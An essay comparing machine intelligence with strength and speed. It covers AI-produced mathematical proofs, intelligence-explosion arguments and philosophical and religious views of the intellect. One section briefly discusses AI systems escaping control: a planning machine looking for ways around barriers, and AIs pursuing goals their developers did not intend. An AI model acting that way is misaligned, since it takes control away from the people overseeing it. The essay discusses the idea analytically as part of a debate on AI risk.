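On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding and that solutions are only a proxy for it. Companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark therefore have a different aim, and the medallists think this harms the subject. Revue21's *Maths et IA* quotes their view that the two sets of aims diverge profoundly.

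For most of history, proof was a good proxy for understanding, because a person could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding why it was true. Machines have made it possible to have a proof without that understanding. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, said after the Riemann proof that mathematicians knew the theorem was true but not why. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained that the ideas in the AI proofs she had examined were buried, according to *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

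The same article gives an example of an AI result that people did learn from. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after a weekend's work with AI. Mathematicians soon understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts this with the enormous progress made a month later on Hadamard matrices (square tables of 1s and −1s with a special pattern), which came with no indication of how it had been achieved. His examples suggest that whether people understand a result depends on the result itself and on how its finders present it.

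Human mathematics has had the same difficulty. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, filled tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no one had fully understood it. The company Axiom Math used AI to translate the whole proof into a form a computer can check, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

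People have also begun to make the Riemann proof understandable. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. Three mathematicians started a joint project on Tao's blog to rewrite the proof for human readers, and by the end of November Rubinstein had published an account of its central steps. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but not by keeping problems unsolved.

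The medallists' objection is persuasive about what mathematicians should value, but they neither show nor claim that machines are worse than people at proving theorems. The objection is relevant to intelligence mainly because it identifies a different goal, explaining a result so that others can use it. Nobody has tested machines on that goal nearly as thoroughly as on proofs.

### What players learned from chess and Go programs

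Game programs have been better than people for longer, so there is evidence about whether people can learn from a machine that does not explain itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, which taught itself the game. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games.

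Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study had only four participants and no untaught players for comparison, and the researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero preferred it.

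In a much larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory over Lee. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than those of earlier years.

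The players had no machine to help them during these games, so the improvement was in their own play. But they had been training with Go programs, and some of the gain may come from memorising sequences that the programs often play. The study does not show how well the players understood why they played better, and it cannot rule out other causes that arose at about the same time.

Together, the two studies suggest that people can probably understand at least some of what a superior machine discovers. Go players had an advantage over mathematicians because they could try an idea and soon see whether they won. Mathematicians have no similar score for checking whether they have understood a proof.

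### Who deserves the credit

Mathematicians use AI so widely that they have had to decide how to acknowledge it. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, when 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect greater openness.

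Quanta also describes three ways of assigning credit. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves credit for people and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its October results. It said outside experts would receive credit for the explanations they wrote, and would make sure these acknowledged the researchers whose ideas the models had used.

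One good reason to reserve authorship for people is that authors should be able to answer questions about a paper and take responsibility for its mistakes. The Riemann proof fits this reasoning poorly, because its human author, Alpöge, could not yet explain all of it. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of his own on the day Alpöge announced his, after working on it for nearly 12 years without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral advisor, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, while Steven Strogatz of Cornell gave Alpöge credit for guiding Claude's exploration.

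Turing said that a teacher should not claim a pupil's discoveries, which would support crediting Claude with the steps that Alpöge did not foresee. But a pupil can enjoy the recognition and build a career on it, and probably neither matters to a program. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, has not decided whether Alpöge may have the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI.

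Authorship credit does not show how capable a machine is, because Anthropic could list Claude as the only author of a proof even if a person had guided Claude at every step, and a journal could refuse to name a program that had worked alone. A better test would give the same problems to people alone, machines alone, and both together. No one has done this with research problems as hard as these.

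### The maker, the best expert and humanity

Deep Blue and AlphaGo clearly surpassed each of their makers at one game. Companies make models like Claude, and the fair comparison is with any single employee. No employee could have solved open problems in as many fields as these models have, and METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. An employee may still be better at judging whether research is finished or what its main result is. Whether a model is more intelligent than its individual makers depends on how much those judgements count.

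Machines have an uneven record against the best experts. No human champion can compete with them at chess or Go, and some of the problems machines solved in 2026 had defeated the best specialists for decades. Yet no model met Epoch's standard, which was the level of its ordinary employees. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably also notice which of their findings was important. In machines these abilities have developed separately, so success at the hardest task in a field is a poor guide to how well a machine will do the easier ones.

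Humanity had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it. In that sense, a machine and one mathematician went beyond what everyone else had achieved. But Claude learned its mathematics from what people had written, and Alpöge chose the approach. A contest between humanity and the machine would have to exclude the human literature from the machine's training, and nobody has proved an important open conjecture with a system trained that way. AlphaZero comes closest, since it surpassed centuries of human play starting from only the rules, but it did so in games where the rules also determine the winner.

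## How intelligence differs from speed and strength

No machine is yet better than people at every mental task, but many writers expect one to be, partly because machines overtook people in strength and speed so long ago. AISafety.info's comparison with skyscrapers, bulldozers and aeroplanes amounts to this argument:

1. People have built things that exceed them in size, strength and speed.
2. Intelligence is a physical capacity too.
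3. Therefore people can build things that exceed them in intelligence.

Nobody disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. The conclusion follows only if human intelligence is well short of the limit and there is some way to exceed it. Being a physical capacity is not enough, because healing a cut is also a physical capacity, and no machine repairs itself nearly as well as a human body does.

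Some people reject the second premise because they think humans have something no machine could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that brains consist of parts, including hundreds of trillions of connections between nerve cells, and that our ignorance of how the parts work together is not evidence of magic. They add that a machine could do the same work differently, just as Deep Blue found winning chess moves by a method quite unlike Kasparov's.

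Deep Blue shows this for only one game. But anyone who claims that some kind of thinking can be done in only one way now has to say which kind, and mathematical proof is no longer a good candidate. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of machine superintelligence, adds that even Roger Penrose's view leaves room for such machines. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but engineers might build a different machine that uses them.

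### Whether people are near the limit

Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence, people can build an equally intelligent machine. Like Turing, he expects people to do this faster than evolution did because they can think ahead. A critic can object that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Evolution's success on Earth is poor evidence against this, because nobody would be here to discuss it if evolution had failed. The objection was stronger in 2010, before training had produced programs that can do research mathematics.

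Chalmers's argument that people could go from matching human intelligence to exceeding it relies on an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But if programmers trained a machine to human level, they could probably get a machine above that level by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons suggests that current methods are extendible, at least for work that a program can check.

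The argument would fail if human intelligence were already close to the maximum. The technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that it isn't, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). He points out that temperature and speed have limits, and thinks intelligence probably has one too. Chalmers grants that physics may impose a limit but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just recently reached it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and suggests that humans are probably the "stupidest possible" species able to start a technological civilisation. He thinks they filled that role because they got there first, not because they suited it best.

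Bostrom's suggestion is a guess about species that never existed, but there are more specific reasons to think the human brain is not the best possible design. AISafety.info notes that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. Developers can run many copies of a trained program, and the copies can share what they learn. Developers can also edit the program's code and try kinds of algorithms that evolution never reached. The program does not need sleep or lose motivation.

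These advantages are good reasons to expect a machine with human-level abilities to surpass humans, but weaker reasons to expect a machine to reach that level, since running a bad program on more computers would not make it intelligent.

### Whether intelligence has a scale

Force is measured in newtons and speed in metres per second. Intelligence has no comparable unit, so it is less clear what exceeding human intelligence would mean. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, after hearing Chalmers speak, complained in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define human-level AI or anything beyond it. In his paper, Chalmers does define a machine above human level as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. But there he assumes that intelligence can be compared between very different systems, which a critic would deny.

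Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this does not make it smarter than people overall. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation had proposed something similar in the early 1960s. He placed people and machines on the same scale of intelligence but gave the scale many dimensions, so a machine could be ahead on one and behind on another.

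Having many dimensions makes some comparisons impossible to settle, but not all of them. Suppose a person and two machines have these invented scores:

| | Calculation | Memory | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Machine A | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Machine B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Machine A beats the person by 27 points to 22 if all four abilities count equally. If persuasion counts three times as much as each of the others, the person wins by 36 to 33. Kelly is right that there is no fact about which of these two is smarter until somebody chooses the weights. But Machine B is ahead of the person under any weights, because it leads in every column. This is true whatever units the scores are in, since all that matters is which score is higher.

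Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009) defines superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains by a wide margin "in every significant cognitive domain". This definition is meaningful even though people can disagree about which domains are significant.

Kelly also predicts that nobody will build anything like Machine B, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once and a general machine will always do worse than specialised ones. He may be right, but a general machine could still outperform people. A van is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it is faster than a porter and carries more. Likewise, a general program could lose to the best chess program and the best drug-design program but beat every person at both tasks.

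Strength also has several dimensions. A weightlifter may be unable to do a gymnast's routine, and a crane can lift a lorry but cannot open a jar. Kelly himself says that no single machine can beat an average person at everything the person does physically. Yet people readily call the crane stronger than a person, because they are thinking of lifting. They do not usually call a calculator more intelligent than an accountant, although it is much better at arithmetic. People will say a machine has surpassed them in strength if it beats them on one dimension, but for intelligence they require it to beat them on most or all.

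Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's proposal to divide how well an agent achieves its goals by the resources it uses, which would give intelligence something closer to a scale. By this standard, a data centre could outperform every scientist and still be less intelligent than any of them, because a brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. This measures efficiency, whereas strength does not depend on the resources used, so a lorry can be stronger than a porter however much fuel it burns.

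### How many other things depend on it

Bostrom observes in his essay that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. Every invention, including the crane, began as someone's idea. Intelligence therefore helps determine which other capacities people have, whereas a crane's strength plays no part in choosing what anyone builds with it. The Oxford Martin School's description of Bostrom's later book compares people's position with that of gorillas, whose future now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, although a gorilla is far stronger than a person.

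Strength is also useful for many purposes. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, spun cotton and pulled trains, and many inventions would have been useless without a source of power. The difference between intelligence and strength is still large, because it took intelligence to work out how to use an engine for each new purpose.

Walsh, who has worked on AI for 40 years, says in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025) that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence. Kelly gives a reason for a similar view. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles, and biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Simulations can replace some of these experiments, but a simulation runs faster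 than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check that the omission did not matter.

A related claim is that success depends more on courage or determination than on intelligence. AISafety.info replies that whatever process improves a machine's intelligence could improve its determination too. This is reasonable for mental traits, but it does not answer Kelly's point, because no mental trait makes cells grow faster. The best reply to Kelly is that a more intelligent scientist can choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would speed up research without making it instant. The dispute is over how much a superior intelligence could accomplish, and a machine could be more intelligent than any person even if it had to wait years for its results.

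### Designers that build better designers

A faster car doesn't help its engineers design the next one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that intelligence is different. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

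Turing said in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good later described how this could happen.

The mechanism depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th after the first will be more than 100 times as intelligent. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. In an intermediate case, with gains of 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, intelligence would grow without limit but take more than 600,000 generations to quadruple.

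Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts that they would set in early. He points out that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person was small compared with the difference in what they could design. This is weak evidence, because Turing could also build on the work of earlier mathematicians and engineers.

Science offers some evidence on the other side. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple enough that many laboratories could have done them. A few years later, a publishable result might require a perfectly clean stack of several such layers, with wires in exact positions. If designing minds is like this, each improvement will be harder than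 the last, and a more intelligent designer may make progress no faster than the one before it. Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, has written at length about how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and he calls the question an open problem.

Greater speed could make up for smaller gains in intelligence. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and works twice as fast. The next generation takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years, though Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series before then. *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, starts the series at an IQ of 150 and reaches about 220 after three years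 and nine months. The slides concede that IQ would presumably stop being a meaningful measure for such machines. A score of 220 is already far rarer than one in all the people who have ever lived, so no test could be calibrated to it.

The shape of the growth also depends on the scale. Suppose successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a test. If a researcher records the number of zeros, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady progress. Chalmers acknowledges this and offers a version of the argument that needs no measure of intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that rises along with it, such as scientific reasoning. It is uncertain whether other abilities would rise along with programming, since machines' abilities have developed unevenly so far.

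Feedback is not unique to intelligence either. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Fund UberTool?* that tools have always improved one another in such loops. He adds that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy. But people designed the tools in every one of those loops. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself, and no earlier tool reached a point like that.

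Even beyond that point, something would have to check that each new machine was better than the last, which Zenil and colleagues regard as the missing step. People could still build a machine more intelligent than themselves without an intelligence explosion, but they would have to design all its successors too, as they do with cars.

### Who chooses the ends

A driver decides where a car goes, but a machine that reasons has to make some choices for itself, because nobody can give it a goal without leaving most of the steps open. If a city told such a machine to secure its water supply, the machine might choose between a dam, a pipeline and higher prices, each of which would harm different people. Good was aware of this difficulty, and his sentence about the last invention, which Bostrom quotes in an extract on Bookmate, ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us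 how to keep it under control".

An engine can also get out of control, but a runaway train stays on its rails and stops when it hits a strong enough barrier, while a machine that plans could look for a way around the barrier. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that making AIs more capable will also make them more driven to pursue difficult goals, and that these will probably not be the goals their developers intended. That is a prediction about the effects of training, and the comparison with engines is not evidence for or against it.

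Chalmers thinks people might first build machines that answer questions and have no goals of their own. He doubts this would last, because sooner or later somebody would build a machine with more independence. Samuel would have said that even then the machine's purposes came from its programmers. That may be true, but a programmer can give a machine a purpose by mistake.

Choices about goals can also affect how intelligent machines become. Unlike a crane, which has no choice about lifting, an intelligent machine might decide that building a more intelligent successor was not in its interests, or its makers might design it to refuse. People might also decide to prevent such machines from being built. Chalmers thinks such obstacles are more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any limit on intelligence itself.

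### Whether one mind can think what another cannot

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that machines will never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. In his view, human hardware is therefore limited only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with pencil and paper or with whatever technology a faster machine uses.

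There might still be ideas that people could not grasp however much time they had. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that Rees's suggestion amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, and is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

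This answer is too quick, because Rees suggests only that some things can be explained to one kind of mind and not to another, which requires nothing supernatural. Deutsch must also show that human understanding has no gaps of its own, and universal computation does not establish that, since a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding the result. One reader in the online discussion says he could have learned the rules of formal logic in kindergarten but would have had no idea why he was applying them. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point earlier by imagining a man who follows a rule book to write replies in Chinese, a language he does not understand.

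Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that more than a fifth of Americans fall in the lowest band of a literacy survey and cannot add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases of brain damage, they lack suitable "software", which they could acquire if they wanted it enough, as an adult could learn Mandarin. This reply is hard to test, because any failure to learn could be due to not wanting it enough. Patel also cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads people to treat them alike.

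Even if Deutsch is right in principle, the remaining differences can be huge. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do 50 years of a person's work in about 26 minutes. Kelly, who is skeptical of superhuman AI, also criticizes arguments from universality on the grounds that computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory.

Deutsch has also used a stricter sense of "universal", in which a computer must imitate others without needing impractically large resources. According to a page at the University of York, an ordinary computer fails this test because it needs exponentially more resources to imitate a quantum computer. A person imitating an ordinary computer with a pencil would not face exponential growth, because each step of the machine takes a roughly fixed amount of writing, but the total can still take longer than a lifetime.

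Strength has its own version of universality. With a bucket and enough time, a person could move as much earth as a bulldozer, but the bulldozer is still stronger. Universality in thinking shows at most that people could, with enough time and help, reach any thought a machine could have. It does not show that intelligence is harder to exceed than strength.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, which the guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A *quality* superintelligence may be no faster than a person, but can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The guide compares these with a baker who can make cakes faster, make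 more of them or make better ones.

Having more people is not equivalent to working faster. In the guide's example, someone who searches the internet for a fact ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together may be only a little quicker than one. A group does better when it can divide the work or when its members know different things.

Of the three forms, Deutsch's argument seems to rule out quality. A better way of thinking is presumably a program, and a slower or duller mind could run it if someone supplied it. Bostrom's view is partly compatible with this. He distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, what it can do as it is, from its *indirect reach*, what it can do by first building something better. All three forms may have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others.

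Still, a difference in quality can be too large for speed to make up. No increase in speed would let Ashby's machine finish in a reasonable time if it tested only whole combinations, while a machine that tests each component separately soon finishes. A person could follow the better method once someone had explained it, but universality does not provide a way to find it. If machines regularly found such methods and people did not, the machines would be more intelligent in practice, even if people could understand every method afterwards.

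A machine that outdid every person at every mental task, but never designed another machine and acted only when asked, would exceed people in intelligence as plainly as a crane exceeds them in strength. The feedback from machines designing better machines, the ability to choose ends, and the number of other things that depend on intelligence are mostly reasons why a more intelligent machine would matter more than a crane. Because intelligence has no unit, it is harder to tell when a machine has passed people, unless it leads on every dimension. The machine would be impossible only if intelligence had a limit close to the human level or if there were no method for going beyond that level. Equivalent obstacles would prevent an engineer from building a stronger crane.

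## Philosophical and religious reasons for valuing intelligence most

One reason for setting intelligence apart is that many philosophers and theologians have held that the intellect makes people human or gives them their worth. Hardly anyone has held this about strength or speed. If they are right, a machine more intelligent than people threatens their standing in a way that a stronger machine, such as a crane, does not. But these writers seldom used "intellect" to mean just the ability to solve problems.

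### Aristotle's rational soul

Aristotle thought that a good carpenter does well what carpenters do, and that human beings might also have a function of their own. In *The Virtues*, an extract from his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he looks for that function by leaving out whatever people share with other living things. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, so what remains is the active life of the part of the soul that has reason. By "soul" he meant whatever makes a living body alive, so plants and animals have souls too. Later in the *Ethics* he says that intellect is the most divine thing in people, because thinking is what the gods do.

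This method suggests why strength and speed never had the same standing as intelligence. Oxen were stronger than people and horses were faster long before anyone built an engine, so engines did not take away a human advantage in either.

However, being unique to humans probably does not make an ability valuable. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that one could equally pick out making fire, or killing things for fun, as distinctively human. If machines can reason, Aristotle's method would also require him to leave out reason, as he left out perception. He could answer that his gods reason too, and that he was comparing people only with other mortal living things. That answer would save his argument, but it would also make machines' reasoning irrelevant to it.

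### The image of God

Genesis says that God made human beings in his own image, but does not explain what the image is. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas identified it with the intellect. In the section of his *Summa Theologiae* titled *The End Or Term Of The Production Of Man*, he reasoned that some things resemble God because they exist, some because they also live, and some because they also know or understand. He considered understanding the closest likeness and concluded that, strictly speaking, only creatures with an intellect are in God's image.

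Angels are among these creatures, and *When Time Is of the Essence* (2001) notes that Aquinas thought they have the image of God to a greater degree than people do. His theology therefore included created minds more intelligent than human ones, although God had made them, not people.

According to a summary by the Catholic Treasury Network, Aquinas held that the image of God lies in the soul's ability to know and love God, not in knowing and loving in general. He writes that every human being has a natural aptitude for this, that the just exercise it imperfectly, and that those in heaven exercise it perfectly (Aquinas.cc). On this account, an unintelligent saint is more like God than a brilliant sinner, and proving theorems would not make a machine more like God.

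Other theologians find the image of God in something besides the intellect. The Swiss theologian Karl Barth found it in relationship, pointing out that Genesis immediately adds that God created humans male and female. Many biblical scholars find it in the task of taking charge of the other animals, which God gives humans in the same passage. Ancient kings also called themselves images of their gods, and set up statues of themselves in lands they ruled. One motive for looking beyond the intellect is the worry that defining humanity by an essence tends to exclude some kinds of people. *When Time Is of the Essence* attributes this worry to the theologian Mary McClintock Fulkerson.

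A machine's intelligence does not threaten the image of God if the image is a relationship, but it might if the image is a task, since a machine could perhaps look after the Earth better than people have. But *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026), an article in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, connects the image with the duty to protect other people's lives and argues that nothing humans make can take over this responsibility. Similarly, someone responsible for a child remains responsible after hiring an excellent nurse.

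### Kant on dignity

Immanuel Kant gave a reason for valuing rational nature that does not depend on scripture. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that rational beings have dignity rather than a price, meaning that nothing else can replace them as an equivalent. He thought they have dignity because they can set their own ends and follow a moral law that they recognise for themselves.

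This capacity is very different from cleverness. Kant wrote that skill and diligence at work have a market price, while wit and a lively imagination have a price that depends on people's tastes. He reserved inner worth for acts like keeping promises and being kind on principle. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that having more understanding than other animals gives people only the value of a useful thing.

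Kant described something close to an amoral superintelligence. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he imagined the most rational being in the world calculating perfectly how to satisfy its desires, without ever suspecting that a moral law existed. That being would lack the capacity on which he thought dignity depends.

In private notes from the 1760s, Kant admitted that he had despised ordinary people for their ignorance until he read Rousseau and learned to honour them.

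On Kant's view, a machine that could only solve problems would have a price, however high, rather than dignity. If it could also set its own ends and act from duty, it would have the same dignity as a person, because Kant's argument covers all rational beings, human or not. He did not think being cleverer gave anyone more dignity. His view is therefore a reason to value rational nature differently from strength, but not a reason to be troubled when a machine is better at mathematics.

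### What the Vatican counts as intelligence

The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, applies this religious tradition to present-day machines. The Vatican accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill and can find solutions its programmers did not foresee. Still, the Vatican concludes that AI has advanced abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

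*Antiqua et Nova* reaches this conclusion by using "intelligence" in a much broader sense than the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Following Aquinas, it counts both step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of a truth as intelligence. It also includes willing, loving and choosing, the use of the body, relationships with other people, conscience, and delight in what is true and good. Its examples include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People can also learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset, and the Vatican thinks no device that works only with data can match what they learn this way. The document therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

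A machine's success at tasks, however difficult or varied, would not count against the Vatican's view. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came almost two years later, does not contradict it, because proving a theorem is a task. The view is also compatible with a machine surpassing its makers at solving problems.

Some other discoveries would count against it. The Vatican writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that this could change. It also relies on AI having no body and not growing up among people, so a robot that learned over many years from touch, injury and friendship would remove two of the differences it states. Strong evidence that a machine had feelings, or that human understanding is only the kind of processing machines do, would count against it even more.

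A machine's statements about its feelings would not be enough, because the Vatican classes a machine's expressions of empathy as simulation. A critic might object that this makes the view untestable. Turing raised a similar objection to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people get around this by politely assuming that everyone does. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people's similar bodies and histories are good evidence that they have similar feelings, whereas a language model learned to write about grief from the writings of people who had felt it.

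Pope Leo XIV has since made similar claims. In an address on 30 October 2026, he said that "machines are tools, not persons", and that AI systems have no experiences, no body, and no joy or pain, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He did not give as a reason that machines are less clever than people. His audience included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

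Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". His concern about who pays for damage is sensible, and it would apply even if machines had feelings. But it would not justify ignoring those feelings, since a child can have rights without being responsible for anything.

### Turing's replies to two objections

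Turing wanted to separate the mind from the body, which the Vatican thinks impossible. In his test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, so its appearance and voice do not matter. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man "for losing in a race against an aeroplane". In effect, he treated speed as irrelevant to whether something can think.

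Turing then considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines. He rejected all of it, but tried to answer in theological terms. He argued that the objection seriously restricts God's power, because God could presumably give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, though one might expect him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a suitably improved brain. The same could be true of a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases, people only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

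A follower of Aquinas can accept that God is free to give a machine a soul and still deny that he has done so. For Aquinas, a soul is what makes a living body the kind of thing it is, not something God adds to a finished object. A computer is not alive, so it has nothing for such a soul to organise. Turing's answer therefore refutes the claim that a thinking machine would be beyond God's power, but it does not refute every religious reason to doubt that one could exist. Turing was unimpressed by such reasons, and recalled that people had once used verses from the Bible against Copernicus.

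Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they cannot exist. He thought few people say this openly, but most who think about the subject feel it. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that they are necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base human superiority on it. He thought the objection needed no refutation and that consolation would be more appropriate.

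He gave no evidence about intellectual people, but the idea is plausible, just as a weightlifter may care more than a librarian about what a crane can do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees a similar wish in *Faust* and *Frankenstein*. In a conversation reproduced in Gardels's *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, he describes them as myths that reassure people that nothing will ever be better than them, because every attempt to create such a thing ends badly. *Frankenstein* fits this reading imperfectly, since the creature is stronger than its maker and at least as eloquent, and much of the harm comes from the maker's neglect.

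Even if Turing was right about the feeling, the people who have it could still be correct, because someone can want a conclusion to be true and also have good arguments for it. "Dreadful" consequences can be an excellent reason not to build a machine, but they don't show that building it is impossible.

### Sentience instead of intelligence

Other philosophers deny that moral status depends on intelligence. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. In a footnote published in 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

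Peter Singer developed the idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that people already accept this among themselves. Few people would say a professor's toothache matters more than a cleaner's. Singer quotes an 1809 letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property.

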